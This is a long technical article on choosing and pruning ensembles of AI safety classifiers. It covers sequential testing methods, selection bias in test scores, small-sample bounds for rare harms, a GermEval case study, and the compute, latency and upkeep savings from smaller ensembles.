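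A member's weight is not the probability that it is the best, because luck alone can give it nearly all the weight. Suppose two equally accurate members disagree on 10,000 items, and which one is wrong each time is as random as a coin toss. The gap between their error counts then has a standard deviation of 100. About a third of the time, one member will have at least 100 fewer errors than the other and hold at least 99.3% of the weight. The weights also never reach zero, so the operator needs a separate rule for dropping members.

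### Successive elimination

Successive elimination includes such a rule. After each batch, the operator puts a confidence interval around every member's score and drops any member whose interval lies wholly below another member's. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the method to Even-Dar and colleagues (2002). If every interval contains the true score, the method cannot drop the best member, because it drops a member only when another member's true score is higher.

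Hoeffding's inequality gives the half-width of an interval that has at most a probability δ of missing the true score after n items:

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For one member checked once on 1,000 items, with δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points either way. Checking nine members after each of ten batches produces 90 intervals, any of which could miss the true value. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, the operator divides δ by 90, which raises the half-width at 1,000 items to about 0.064.

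Two intervals of that size overlap unless the scores are at least 12.8 points apart. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed, so distinguishing members 5 points apart takes about 6,550 items, and 2 points apart takes about 41,000. Recall is measured only on harmful items, so if 10% of the items are harmful, the 5-point comparison needs about 65,500 items in all.

Comparing the members item by item is much more efficient, because items on which two members agree don't affect the difference between them. If two members disagree on 5% of 1,000 items, the difference in their accuracy is uncertain by only about 2.7 points either way, even after correcting for 360 comparisons (all 36 pairs of nine members, ten times each). This figure uses a normal approximation, which is less strict than Hoeffding's inequality, but the gain in precision is large enough to matter.

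### When to stop

The correction for ten checks matters because repeatedly checking results and stopping when they seem clear produces false conclusions. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after each of ten equal batches, finds a difference between two equally good members about 19% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals designed for a fixed number of questions and recommends confidence sequences, wider intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks. An operator who plans exactly ten checks can use the simpler correction above, but one who may keep adding batches needs a confidence sequence.

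Successive elimination could run for a very long time if two members are almost equal. The algorithm in *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) avoids this by also stopping when the possible difference between survivors is too small to matter. It then chooses a survivor at random, but an operator of a safety ensemble would do better to choose the cheapest.

Testing can also stop once the estimates are precise enough, regardless of which classifier is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a rule for testing language models that ends the test once the interval is narrower than a chosen width. The items must come in random order, and the model must not change during the test. A commercial moderation service might not meet the second condition, because its provider may update the classifier between batches.

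If money for labels is the main limit, the operator can fix the budget in advance. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) analyses successive rejects, a method that divides the budget into phases of preset length and drops the member with the lowest average after each phase. The test always ends on schedule, but the method drops a member even when the evidence against it is weak. Losing a useful member of a safety ensemble may be worse than paying for it a little longer, so a rule that waits for clear evidence seems the better default.

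### Aegis and its repeated cycle

In 2024, NVIDIA's Aegis applied exponential weighting to three safety classifiers, which Ghosh and colleagues called experts. They fine-tuned two from Meta's Llama Guard, a strict one that treated items labelled "needs caution" as unsafe and a permissive one that treated them as safe. The third, also strict, came from NeMo43B, an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. The best expert depended on the data. The permissive Llama Guard had the highest F1 of the three on OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.77) but the lowest on NVIDIA's own test set (0.76, compared with 0.85 and 0.89).

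For each item, Aegis collects a verdict from every expert, then uses the verdict of one expert picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. It then receives feedback on the correct answer and updates all the weights. Ghosh and colleagues expected a safety compliance team to provide the feedback. They considered a model judge less suitable because it raises privacy concerns, makes errors and might not follow a custom policy.

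The algorithm comes with a guarantee about regret, which is its expected total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Suppose there are K experts and T items, with losses between 0 and 1. Let L be the algorithm's expected total loss and L\* the best expert's. The total weight starts at K, and each item shrinks it by an amount tied to the algorithm's own expected loss, so it ends no higher than K × exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It also cannot end lower than the best expert's weight, exp(−ηL\*). Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives:

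L − L\* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

With three experts, η = 0.05 and 1,680 items, the size of OpenAI's dataset, the algorithm should make at most about 32 more errors than the best expert. If η is chosen optimally for a given T, the bound on regret grows in proportion to √(T log K), the form that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Quadrupling the number of items then only doubles the bound, so the average regret allowed per item falls towards zero. The proof makes no assumption about how the items arise, so the guarantee holds even if the traffic changes during the test.

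Ghosh and colleagues considered it infeasible to run every expert on all traffic or to have feedback available all the time, so they proposed alternating between two phases. In a short adaptation phase of m items, all the experts run and Aegis receives feedback until its regret stabilises. In a much longer phase of p items, Aegis prunes the ensemble to its best expert, which the compliance team monitors. All the experts then run again in another adaptation phase, when the operator can also add new experts or replace poor ones.

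To test the algorithm, Ghosh and colleagues fed it items from OpenAI's dataset one at a time, hid the dataset's labels and used GPT-4 as the judge. With η = 0.05, it performed nearly as well as the best expert. In a variant, they added a random perturbation to the weights at each update, set η to 0.26 and averaged the results of 20 trials. The perturbation lets the algorithm switch experts more easily. Without it, the algorithm can stay too long with an expert that has started to do badly. For example, if an expert has made 100 fewer errors than its rival but then starts making one more error than the rival in every ten items, the rival needs 1,000 items to catch up. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that the randomness makes it harder for an attacker to know which expert will judge an item.

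The simulation shows that the weights can identify the expert that agrees most with GPT-4, which may not be the one that best follows a human policy. It tested the adaptation algorithm on one dataset but did not test alternating short and long phases. How long the adaptation phase must be in that design, and how much harm gets through before the next one, are still unknown.

### From the best member to the best subset

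A weighting method can have low regret against the best single member without identifying the best subset. In the earlier example, members A, B and C miss 20, 22 and 70 of 100 harmful items. With η = 0.05 and a loss of 1 for each miss, exponential weighting gives A 50% of the weight, B 46% and C 4%. An operator who removes the member with the lowest weight would drop C, although C is the best partner for A under the any-flag rule. After ten such batches, C's weight is practically zero. Successive elimination on individual recall would also drop C, so more testing would only increase confidence in the wrong choice. *Boss LLM*, by Feng, Khare and colleagues, extends exponential weighting to give low regret in every category of prompt, which should help with specialists but still doesn't select a subset.

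Liu and Etesami's *Online Mixture of Experts* (NeurIPS, 2025) compares its algorithms with the best committee instead of the best individual. One of them, Successive Expert Elimination, starts with all the experts and estimates a confidence interval for each one's accuracy. When one expert's interval falls wholly below another's, that expert and all those ranked below it become candidates for removal. The algorithm then checks whether adding candidates back, from the highest-ranked down, would at any point improve the majority vote of the remaining experts. It removes the group only if none of these additions would help, so an expert can stay even if it is less accurate than others.

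On a set of common-sense questions, the algorithm kept three of five language models and reached 81.0% accuracy, the best any committee could achieve by the paper's calculation. An older method reached 66.4%. In a simulation with 20 artificial experts, the algorithm reached 98.0%, while the best committee, which had nine members, reached 99.2%. Liu and Etesami also describe an algorithm that keeps every expert but finds the best voting weights. With nine models, it reached 92.7% on a set of mathematics problems, but it saves no computing when the ensemble runs.

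These calculations use only the experts' individual accuracies and assume independent errors, so the best committee is always the top few experts. Liu and Etesami argue that their guarantees survive correlated errors because the algorithm never uses the correlations, but ignoring correlations is a weakness when choosing a safety ensemble. Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time but make identical errors, and two others are right 75% of the time with independent errors. The formula predicts 92.6% accuracy for a vote of all five, but the actual accuracy is 80% because the three identical members always outvote the other two. One of the three plus the two weaker members would reach 86%, but the algorithm cannot find that committee by ranking individuals. The algorithm would also need changes to work for an any-flag ensemble, where adding a member never reduces recall.

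A batch test can account for correlations between members by treating each subset as a competitor, because the stored verdicts reflect those correlations. With nine members, checking all 511 subsets ten times produces 5,110 intervals, compared with 90 for checking the members individually. The half-width at 1,000 items rises only from 0.064 to 0.078, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals. Returning to 0.064 takes about 50% more items. This calculation holds only if the operator fixes the combination rule and thresholds before the test. The operator can stop running a member once no surviving subset contains it, though running it to the end often costs little compared with labelling.

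Dropping members after very small batches carries a different risk, illustrated by Armstrong and Larson's experiments in *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning* (2024). They started with 350 simple classifiers and trained them on one batch of data after another. After each batch, they removed a fixed proportion of the classifiers, those with the lowest average accuracy so far, and passed each one's voting weight to a more accurate classifier, as voters in a liquid democracy can delegate their votes. They stopped when ten classifiers remained or the data ran out, then trained the remaining classifiers on all the data.

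The cautious version used batches of 65 examples and removed 5% of the classifiers each time. The fast version used batches of 25 and removed 85%, so it got from 350 to ten in about two rounds. The table gives accuracy on four of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | All 350 | Cautious pruning | Fast pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 86.0% | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| Chess endgames | 91.0% | 94.7% | 90.8% |
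| Radar signals | 85.4% | 85.3% | 80.2% |
| Online shoppers | 86.9% | 84.3% | 76.8% |

Fast pruning cut the amount of training to about 3% of the original but was less accurate than cautious pruning on all eight datasets. Small batches may be part of the reason. The Hoeffding half-width for 25 examples is 27 percentage points, so the first round removed most of the classifiers on very little evidence. Fast pruning also removed far more classifiers at a time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Armstrong and Larson's classifiers were also still learning, and the scores used to prune them came from the training data. An operator testing finished safety classifiers should use examples they have not trained on.

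## How far the test results can be trusted

The intervals used to decide when to stop testing make the operator less likely to drop a good member, but they don't correct the score of the chosen subset. That score is usually too high, because the operator picked the subset for doing well on the same items used to score it.

### Why the winner looks too good

A subset's measured recall is its true recall plus some luck in which items the test included. Choosing the subset with the highest measured recall therefore tends to favor subsets that were lucky as well as those that detect well, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

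Nine members can form 84 trios. Suppose every trio has a true recall of 90% and the test contains 500 harmful items. The standard error of each measured recall is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. If the 84 measured recalls were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, or about 93.3%. An operator who believed that figure would expect the trio to miss 6.7% of harmful items, but it would actually miss 10%.

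Many of the trios share one or two members, so their measured recalls tend to be too high or too low together. If the measured recalls of any two trios have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls from 3.3 points to 2.3 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1.5 when ρ is 0.8.

Inflation grows with more candidates and shrinks with more items. If all 511 subsets of the nine members had independent scores, the best score would be 4.1 points too high. With 125 harmful items instead of 500, every figure here would roughly double. A greedy search scores fewer subsets, but its results can still be inflated. *GeNeX* (2026) explains that each step can fit chance variation in the validation data, so the inflation builds up as the ensemble grows.

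The selection bias is largest when the candidates are nearly equal. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the bias builds up while several models are close to the lead and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead. A trio that is truly five points better than the rest would score highest on almost every test.

With little data, selecting by test results can make a useless classifier look good. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated sets of 40 samples in which the two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than chance. They tuned classifiers by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, and recorded the estimated error for the best settings. For one type of classifier, this estimate was below 30% on 38% of the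 data sets, although the true error was 50%.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found a smaller bias on 13 standard data sets. Choosing a classifier's two settings on all the data before cross-validation made its error rate look too low on every set, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This bias is often about as large as the difference between competing algorithms.

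An inflated score matters less when the best candidate still wins, as it often does. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. In about 60% of the runs, the final winner did at least as well on new data as every earlier leader in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the settings the search had started with. They also cite a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues that found little overfitting in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, even though entrants scored many models on the same public test set.

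In *Q(D)O-ES* (2023), ensembles selected on validation data beat the best single model on average, but their gains were smaller on the test data than on the validation data. Very small validation sets make selection erratic. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), the validation set had only 200 items, so each item changed accuracy by half a percentage point. Some choices between ensembles were decided by a single item, and others were exact ties.

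### Separate data for each decision

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen subset on labelled items that were not used to choose it. The operator also sets thresholds from data, and so needs three separate sets: one for selecting members, one for setting thresholds and one for the final estimate.

Thresholds need their own data because a search that limits false positives favours subsets that happened to raise few false alarms on the selection set. Thresholds set on the same harmless items would be too low, and the ensemble would exceed its false positive limit in use. Even a threshold set on fresh items is imprecise. If the operator sets it so that the ensemble flags 20 of 2,000 harmless items, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

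The classifiers' own scores can't replace this step. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of nine safety classifiers with how often they were right. Many were overconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy varied widely by data set. For WildGuard, it was 4 points on one set of prompts and 34 on another. A score of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different levels of accuracy on different data, so an operator can't use the scores to choose a threshold without testing.

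The final set gives an unbiased estimate only if it influences no decisions. If the operator dislikes the result, picks another subset and scores it on the same items, the final set has become selection data.

When harmful examples are scarce, splitting them makes the final estimate less precise. Dividing 500 harmful items equally among three sets leaves about 167 for the final estimate, which raises its standard error from 1.3 to 2.3 points. Cross-validation uses the items more efficiently. The operator divides the labelled items into five parts, selects members and sets thresholds on four of them, and scores the result on the fifth. After five rounds, every item has been used once to test a subset chosen without it. The operator then repeats the selection and threshold-setting on all the items to choose the subset to deploy. This takes almost no extra computing if the members' scores are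 already stored.

In nested cross-validation, the selection step runs its own cross-validation inside each round. Varma and Simon found that this gave an almost unbiased estimate if every choice based on the data was made inside the loop. For an ensemble, those choices include the combination rule if the operator chose it by comparing results.

The average from the five rounds measures the performance of the selection procedure more than that of any particular subset, since different rounds may pick different classifiers. If they do, several subsets are probably about equally good, and the operator can reasonably choose the one that takes the least compute to run.

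If there is too little data to split, the statistical correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives valid confidence intervals for the winning trio. It allows any dependence between candidates, so the trios can share classifiers.

The operator also needs a rule for deciding whether a difference is large enough to act on. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied updates to models for tabular and clinical data, where the usual rule is to accept any update that improves the validation score. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates, depending on the collection of data sets, were no better than the old model on new data. The share was 38% to 64% for validation gains of half a point or less, but at most 4% for gains above two points.

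Sunaryono's stricter rule selects each update on one part of the data and tests it on another. It then resamples the results many times to find a lower bound on the gain, and accepts the update only if that bound exceeds a fixed margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. An operator who prunes to save money can accept a small loss, so the equivalent test would check whether the lower bound on the change in recall is above, say, minus one point.

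### What a few examples can show

Separate data can't make up for a shortage of examples. Suppose the test includes ten examples of one kind of harm, and a member has no unique catches among them. If the member's true unique-catch rate for that harm is u, the chance of seeing none in n independent examples is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

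| Examples of the harm | Highest plausible unique-catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a member was never the only one to catch an item in ten test examples, it may still be the only one that catches about a quarter of such items. If users send 1,000 of them a month, removing the member could let through as many as 260 more. With more than about 30 examples, the upper bound on this share is close to 3/n, where n is the number of examples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

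The bound applies to one member and one kind of harm. An operator who checks nine members against ten kinds of harm calculates 90 bounds and needs to replace 0.05 with 0.05/90, the same correction as for repeated checks. This raises the bound to 53% for ten examples and 2.5% for 300.

The usual formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A member that catches ten out of ten harmful items would therefore seem to have a recall of exactly 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the paper's recommended alternatives, runs from 72% to 100%.

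Collecting 300 examples of a rare harm by random sampling can be impractical. If one item in 10,000 contains the harm, the operator would have to label about three million items. In practice, someone has to search for examples or write them, and these may differ from what real users send.

### Repeated prompts and wrong labels

All these calculations assume that the test items are independent. In safety tests they often aren't, because testers reword one harmful request many times, and a member that catches one version will probably catch most of the others.

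Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests of language models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated from independent questions. For groups of equal size, a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) cites, gives the factor by which the variance grows:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

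Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 500 harmful items are ten versions each of 50 requests and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The test then gives about as much information as 91 independent items, and the standard error for a recall of 90% is 3.1 points instead of 1.3. If a member always treats all versions of a request alike, 300 versions of ten requests provide no more evidence than ten examples, and the bound on its unique-catch rate goes back to 26%. The operator also needs to keep all versions of a request together when splitting the data. Otherwise the final set will contain versions of requests that were already used to choose the subset.

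Splitting the data doesn't protect against wrong labels, because the same reviewers or model judge usually label every part. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked model judges to rate records of AI agents' actions under a written safety policy. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. A larger judge showed no change beyond that variation.

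Label errors especially distort counts of unique catches. If a batch has 9,000 harmless items and the judge wrongly labels 2% of them harmful, 180 items are mislabeled. A useless member that flags 5% of harmless text at random will flag about nine of those, and if no other member flags them, it appears to have nine unique catches. Conversely, if the judge labels a subtle harmful item harmless, a specialist's unique catch counts as a false alarm. The operator can limit both problems with little extra work by having people recheck only the items on which the competing subsets disagree.

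### The Nürnberg ensembles at GermEval

GermEval 2026, the German competition that Steigerwald and colleagues won, gives a rare chance to compare the scores used to choose ensembles of harm classifiers with those ensembles' scores on hidden data. It used tweets from a right-wing extremist network, and its four tasks were to detect calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, statements about violence, and criminal defamation. The organisers scored each task by macro-F1 over all its classes, so a very rare class counted as much as the harmless majority. The violence task had six classes. Of its 16,431 training tweets, 15,901 were harmless and only 27 glorified violence.

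Steigerwald and colleagues trained 469 models, using five language models and two training methods. They trained some on all four tasks, some on one task, and some on only the harmful classes of one task. For each combination of these choices, they divided the training tweets into five parts and trained five models, leaving out a different part each time. The three best of the five then formed one of an ensemble's three groups of voters.

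The researchers estimated an ensemble's performance by counting votes on each tweet only from models that had not trained on it. This left three votes per tweet, one from each combination. No model was tested on its own training data, but the researchers also used the resulting scores to choose between ensembles, so the chosen ensemble's score may still be inflated by the winner's curse.

They submitted six ensembles for each task. Across the 24 results, internal and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.95 and differed by 3.3 points on average. Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that the internal score ranked the submissions well. However, much of that correlation comes from differences between tasks. Scores for calls to action were in the high 80s on the hidden test, while those for violence were in the low 50s, and the internal scores also showed that violence was harder. An operator choosing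 an ensemble needs the internal score to work within one task, and their published scores give a less reassuring picture there:

| Task | Correlation within the task | Hidden score of the internal favourite | Best hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | −0.15 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Democratic order | 0.26 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| Violence | −0.61 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
| Defamation | 0.90 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

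Picking the submission with the highest internal score would have selected the best of the six on two tasks, but the fifth-best on violence and the worst on the democratic order. The winning scores are probably slightly inflated, because each is the best of six attempts at the hidden test.

The correlation for calls to action is low because the six hidden scores lie within 1.2 points of one another, which leaves little difference to predict. The correlation for the democratic order is low mainly because of one submission, in which a small model trained only on harmful classes flagged too much. Without that submission, the correlation is 0.88. Larger models in the same role did well on the hidden test.

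On violence, the internal score rose by 14.7 points from the weakest submission to the strongest, while the hidden score tended to fall. With only six submissions, the correlation of −0.61 could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that higher internal scores made the ensembles worse. But the large internal gains clearly didn't carry over to the hidden test. Steigerwald and colleagues found that the ensembles with the highest internal scores had improved on the rare classes in cross-validation but lost those gains on the hidden test.

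Each fifth of the training data contained only five or six tweets glorifying violence. If the 4,108 hidden test tweets had the same mix, about seven of them glorified violence, and classifying one more of those correctly could raise the overall score by nearly two points. The six scores on the hidden tweets are all within 4.5 points of one another, so even their order is uncertain.

Test scores can rank ensembles well but still fail where harmful classes are rare. The internal score worked best on defamation, which had 415 harmful training tweets in a single class, and worst on violence, whose five harmful classes had 27 to 197 each. Four tasks are too few to determine how many examples are enough. As a safeguard that requires no labels, Steigerwald and colleagues discarded any ensemble that classified far fewer test tweets as harmless than the training data suggested. An operator could run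 the same check on live traffic.

The researchers also measured how often the nine voters in each winning ensemble agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 on calls to action, where the choice of voters hardly affected the score, and 0.14 on the democratic order, where the choice mattered most. The researchers regard low agreement as a sign, though not proof, of a well-composed ensemble. The 0.14 is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of those voters had been trained only on harmful classes and could never answer "harmless", the correct label for about 87% of the training tweets. They were bound to disagree with the others most of the time.

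Steigerwald and colleagues also tested the ensemble without its third group of voters, which is close to pruning. The internal score fell by 2.3 points on calls to action, 8.3 on the democratic order, 5.7 on violence and 3.6 on defamation. They caution that part of each loss comes from having fewer voters, regardless of what the third group contributes. The internal estimate has only one vote per group, so dropping a group leaves two. Ties go to the harmless class, so both votes would have to agree on a harmful label.

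Their first two submissions allow a better comparison, because the second kept the first one's six voters and added three more. The gains from the third group were:

| Task | Internal gain | Hidden gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Democratic order | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Violence | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Defamation | 1.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the third group added 3.3 points to the internal score but only 1.0 to the hidden one. An operator relying on internal scores would have overestimated the loss from removing these voters on three of the four tasks and underestimated it on defamation. Each hidden gain is a single observation from models trained only once, so the smaller gains could be noise.

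## What a smaller ensemble saves

In the German competition, adding a third group of voters raised the ensembles' scores on hidden data by an average of only 1.0 point. Whether such a gain justifies keeping the extra members depends on the resources they use. Removing them can save computation, waiting time, memory, storage and upkeep, but rarely all by the same proportion. The operator also has to spend resources on the test before saving any.

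### Computation

If every member runs on every input, the cost per input is the sum of the members' costs:

C(S) = Σ cᵢ, summed over the members i in S

Running member i once takes cᵢ units of compute, and running every member of a set S once takes C(S), the sum of their cᵢ. Pruning the full ensemble E to a subset S saves C(E) − C(S) per input, which is the compute the removed members would have used.

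For a member on a rented machine that handles one input at a time, the cost of a million inputs is the machine's hourly price times the milliseconds per input, divided by 3.6. (A million inputs at one millisecond each take 1,000 seconds, or 1/3.6 of an hour.) Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, estimated this cost from Amazon's cloud prices for classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules:

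| Classifier | Hardware | Time per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

An ensemble of all five would cost $30.96 per million prompts. Dropping Gemma-2B would save 44% of that, while dropping the support vector machine would save about half a percent. The number of members removed is therefore a poor guide to the saving unless the members cost about the same.

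These prices are rough. Majhi and colleagues timed the GPU classifiers on a more powerful GPU than the one they priced, so the real costs are probably higher. The cost per prompt also rises if the machine sits idle part of the time and falls if it processes prompts in batches. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) found in *GLiGuard* that their small guard model handled 34 texts per second one at a time and 253 per second in batches of 16.

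The sum also overstates the saving when members share work. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) compared seven small classifiers that all read the same embedding, a list of 384 numbers representing the prompt's meaning. Each prompt took about 38 milliseconds, mostly to compute the embedding. An operator who ran several of these classifiers together would compute the embedding once, so switching one off would save a few milliseconds at most. In such cases the formula needs a separate term for the shared step, which drops to zero only when the operator removes the last member that uses it. Removing Anthropic's linear probe would similarly save little, because the protected model has already done nearly all the computation the probe needs.

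### Latency

Latency is the time an input waits for the ensemble's verdict. If the members run one after another, it is the sum of their times. If they run in parallel, it is the time of the slowest:

| Members' times (ms) | One after another | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 200 ms | 40 ms |
| 40, 40, 40 | 120 ms | 40 ms |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 200 | 340 ms | 200 ms |
| 20, 30, 40, 50 | 140 ms | 50 ms |

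Removing two of five equally fast members cuts the wait by 40% if they run in sequence but saves no time if they run in parallel. In the unequal ensemble, removing the slowest member cuts the parallel wait from 200 to 50 milliseconds, while removing the other four would leave it at 200. The parallel results assume that each member has enough hardware to itself. Members that compete for one GPU slow one another down, so removing any of them may shorten the wait.

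Pruning also speeds up parallel ensembles slightly because each member's response time varies from one input to the next. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that Uber uses to check requests to its AI agents and the agents' replies. On one GPU receiving 50 requests a second, half the calls took 25 milliseconds or less, but 1% took more than 104. If an ensemble had nine such members with independent delays, 8.6% of inputs would wait longer than 104 milliseconds for at least one member, compared with 4.9% for an ensemble of five. The real difference is probably smaller, since a long input tends to slow every member.

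According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an operator can often hide the delay an input check causes by running it alongside the main model, but an output check may have to hold back the reply until it finishes. If an input ensemble already finishes before the main model starts to answer, pruning it saves money but doesn't get replies to users any sooner.

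Recent measurements show how widely guard models differ. Zaratiana and colleagues timed four on the same A100 GPU, with texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words):

| Model | Parameters | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26–73 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 85–314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 421–454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 423–486 ms |

Model size is a poor guide to speed here. ShieldGemma is the largest of the four but is faster than both Qwen3Guard models because it outputs a single yes or no, while they generate a longer verdict. Uber's guard model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In Pal and colleagues' tests of candidates, its median time was 95 milliseconds, compared with 170 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

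Speed also depends on the set-up. In *RealGuard* (2026), guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds, so the largest was about six times as fast as the Qwen3Guard model of the same size in the table. An operator should therefore time the members on the hardware and software that will run them. Models hosted by an outside company add network delays, which kept OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from consistently meeting Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds. In a parallel ensemble, removing an externally hosted model may be the only cut that shortens the wait.

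### Memory, storage and upkeep

A member occupies GPU memory even when idle. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists small guard models that need 1 to 3 GB and a reasoning model, GuardReasoner, that needs up to 78 GB. Operators rent whole GPUs, so removing members saves money only if the rest fit on fewer GPUs. Suppose each GPU holds 80 GB and an ensemble has one 78 GB member and five 3 GB members. The total is 93 GB, so the operator needs two GPUs. Removing four of the small members leaves 81 GB, which still needs two, but removing the large one leaves 15 GB, which fits on one.

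A smaller ensemble needs less disk space for its members' weights. Disk space is cheap, however, and an operator who keeps the removed members in case they are needed again saves none.

Upkeep can matter more, though it is harder to estimate. At Uber, a change to a guard's policy must pass tests on three sets of examples and a human review. It then runs on live traffic without affecting users, then on a limited share of traffic before full release. Pal and colleagues considered a two-part design, in which a fast comparison with stored examples would settle the clear cases and a language model would judge the rest. They rated this design as highly for accuracy as the language model alone, but chose the language model alone partly because it was simpler to operate.

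Each change to a member requires a new round of checks, because it can alter the ensemble's combined verdict. If each member changes four times a year, cutting the ensemble from nine members to five reduces the rounds of checks from 36 a year to 20. The operator avoids those 16 rounds only by retiring the removed members, since keeping them up to date for a later test would require much of the same work.

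### The break-even volume

Pruning pays for itself once the savings cover the cost of the test:

break-even volume = testing cost / (C(E) − C(S))

Suppose an operator runs the five classifiers that Majhi and colleagues priced and is considering removing DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2B. The test uses 10,000 prompts, and three people label each one at an assumed 10 cents per label, which comes to $3,000. Forty hours of staff time at an assumed $100 an hour adds $4,000. Running all five classifiers on the test prompts costs only 31 cents. The total is about $7,000, and the pruned ensemble saves $21.22 per million prompts:

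$7,000 / $21.22 per million ≈ 330 million prompts

At a million prompts a day, the operator breaks even after about 11 months. If the operator repeats the whole test every three months, the savings cover its cost only when traffic exceeds about 3.6 million prompts a day.

Removing expensive members recovers the testing cost much sooner. If the removed members were large language models that cost $1,000 per million prompts, the break-even volume would be 7 million prompts, or one week of the same traffic. The testing cost should include only what the operator would not have spent anyway. An operator who already labels prompts to set thresholds and measure recall can prune for little more than the cost of staff time.

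Computing costs can also be small compared with the cost of errors. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and pruning lowers recall by one percentage point. The ensemble then misses ten more harmful prompts per million, so if pruning saves $21.22 in computing per million prompts, it loses money when a miss costs more than $2.12 on average. But if pruning lowers the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, the ensemble flags about 1,000 fewer harmless prompts per million. At 10 cents for each human review, that saves about $100, nearly five times the saving on computing.

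### How performance changed with size in BAGEL

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures how an ensemble's performance depends on the number of members it runs. The paper's ensemble, BAGEL, has nine members. Each is a copy of Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta, fine-tuned on a different dataset. The datasets range from about 1,000 to about 253,000 prompts.

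For each new prompt, BAGEL draws some of its members at random, shifts each member's score so that the member's own threshold falls at 0.5, and averages the shifted scores. It flags the prompt if the average is at least 0.5. The test set had 4,243 malicious prompts and 1,097 harmless ones from five other datasets, which the researchers had not used for training or for setting thresholds.

| Members per prompt | F1 | Parameters | Memory for those members | Prompts per second |
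|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 86 million | 1.04 GB | 197 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 172 million | 2.08 GB | 99 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 258 million | 3.12 GB | 66 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 430 million | 5.20 GB | 39 |
| 7 | 0.761 | 602 million | 7.28 GB | 28 |
| 9 | 0.764 | 774 million | 9.36 GB | 22 |

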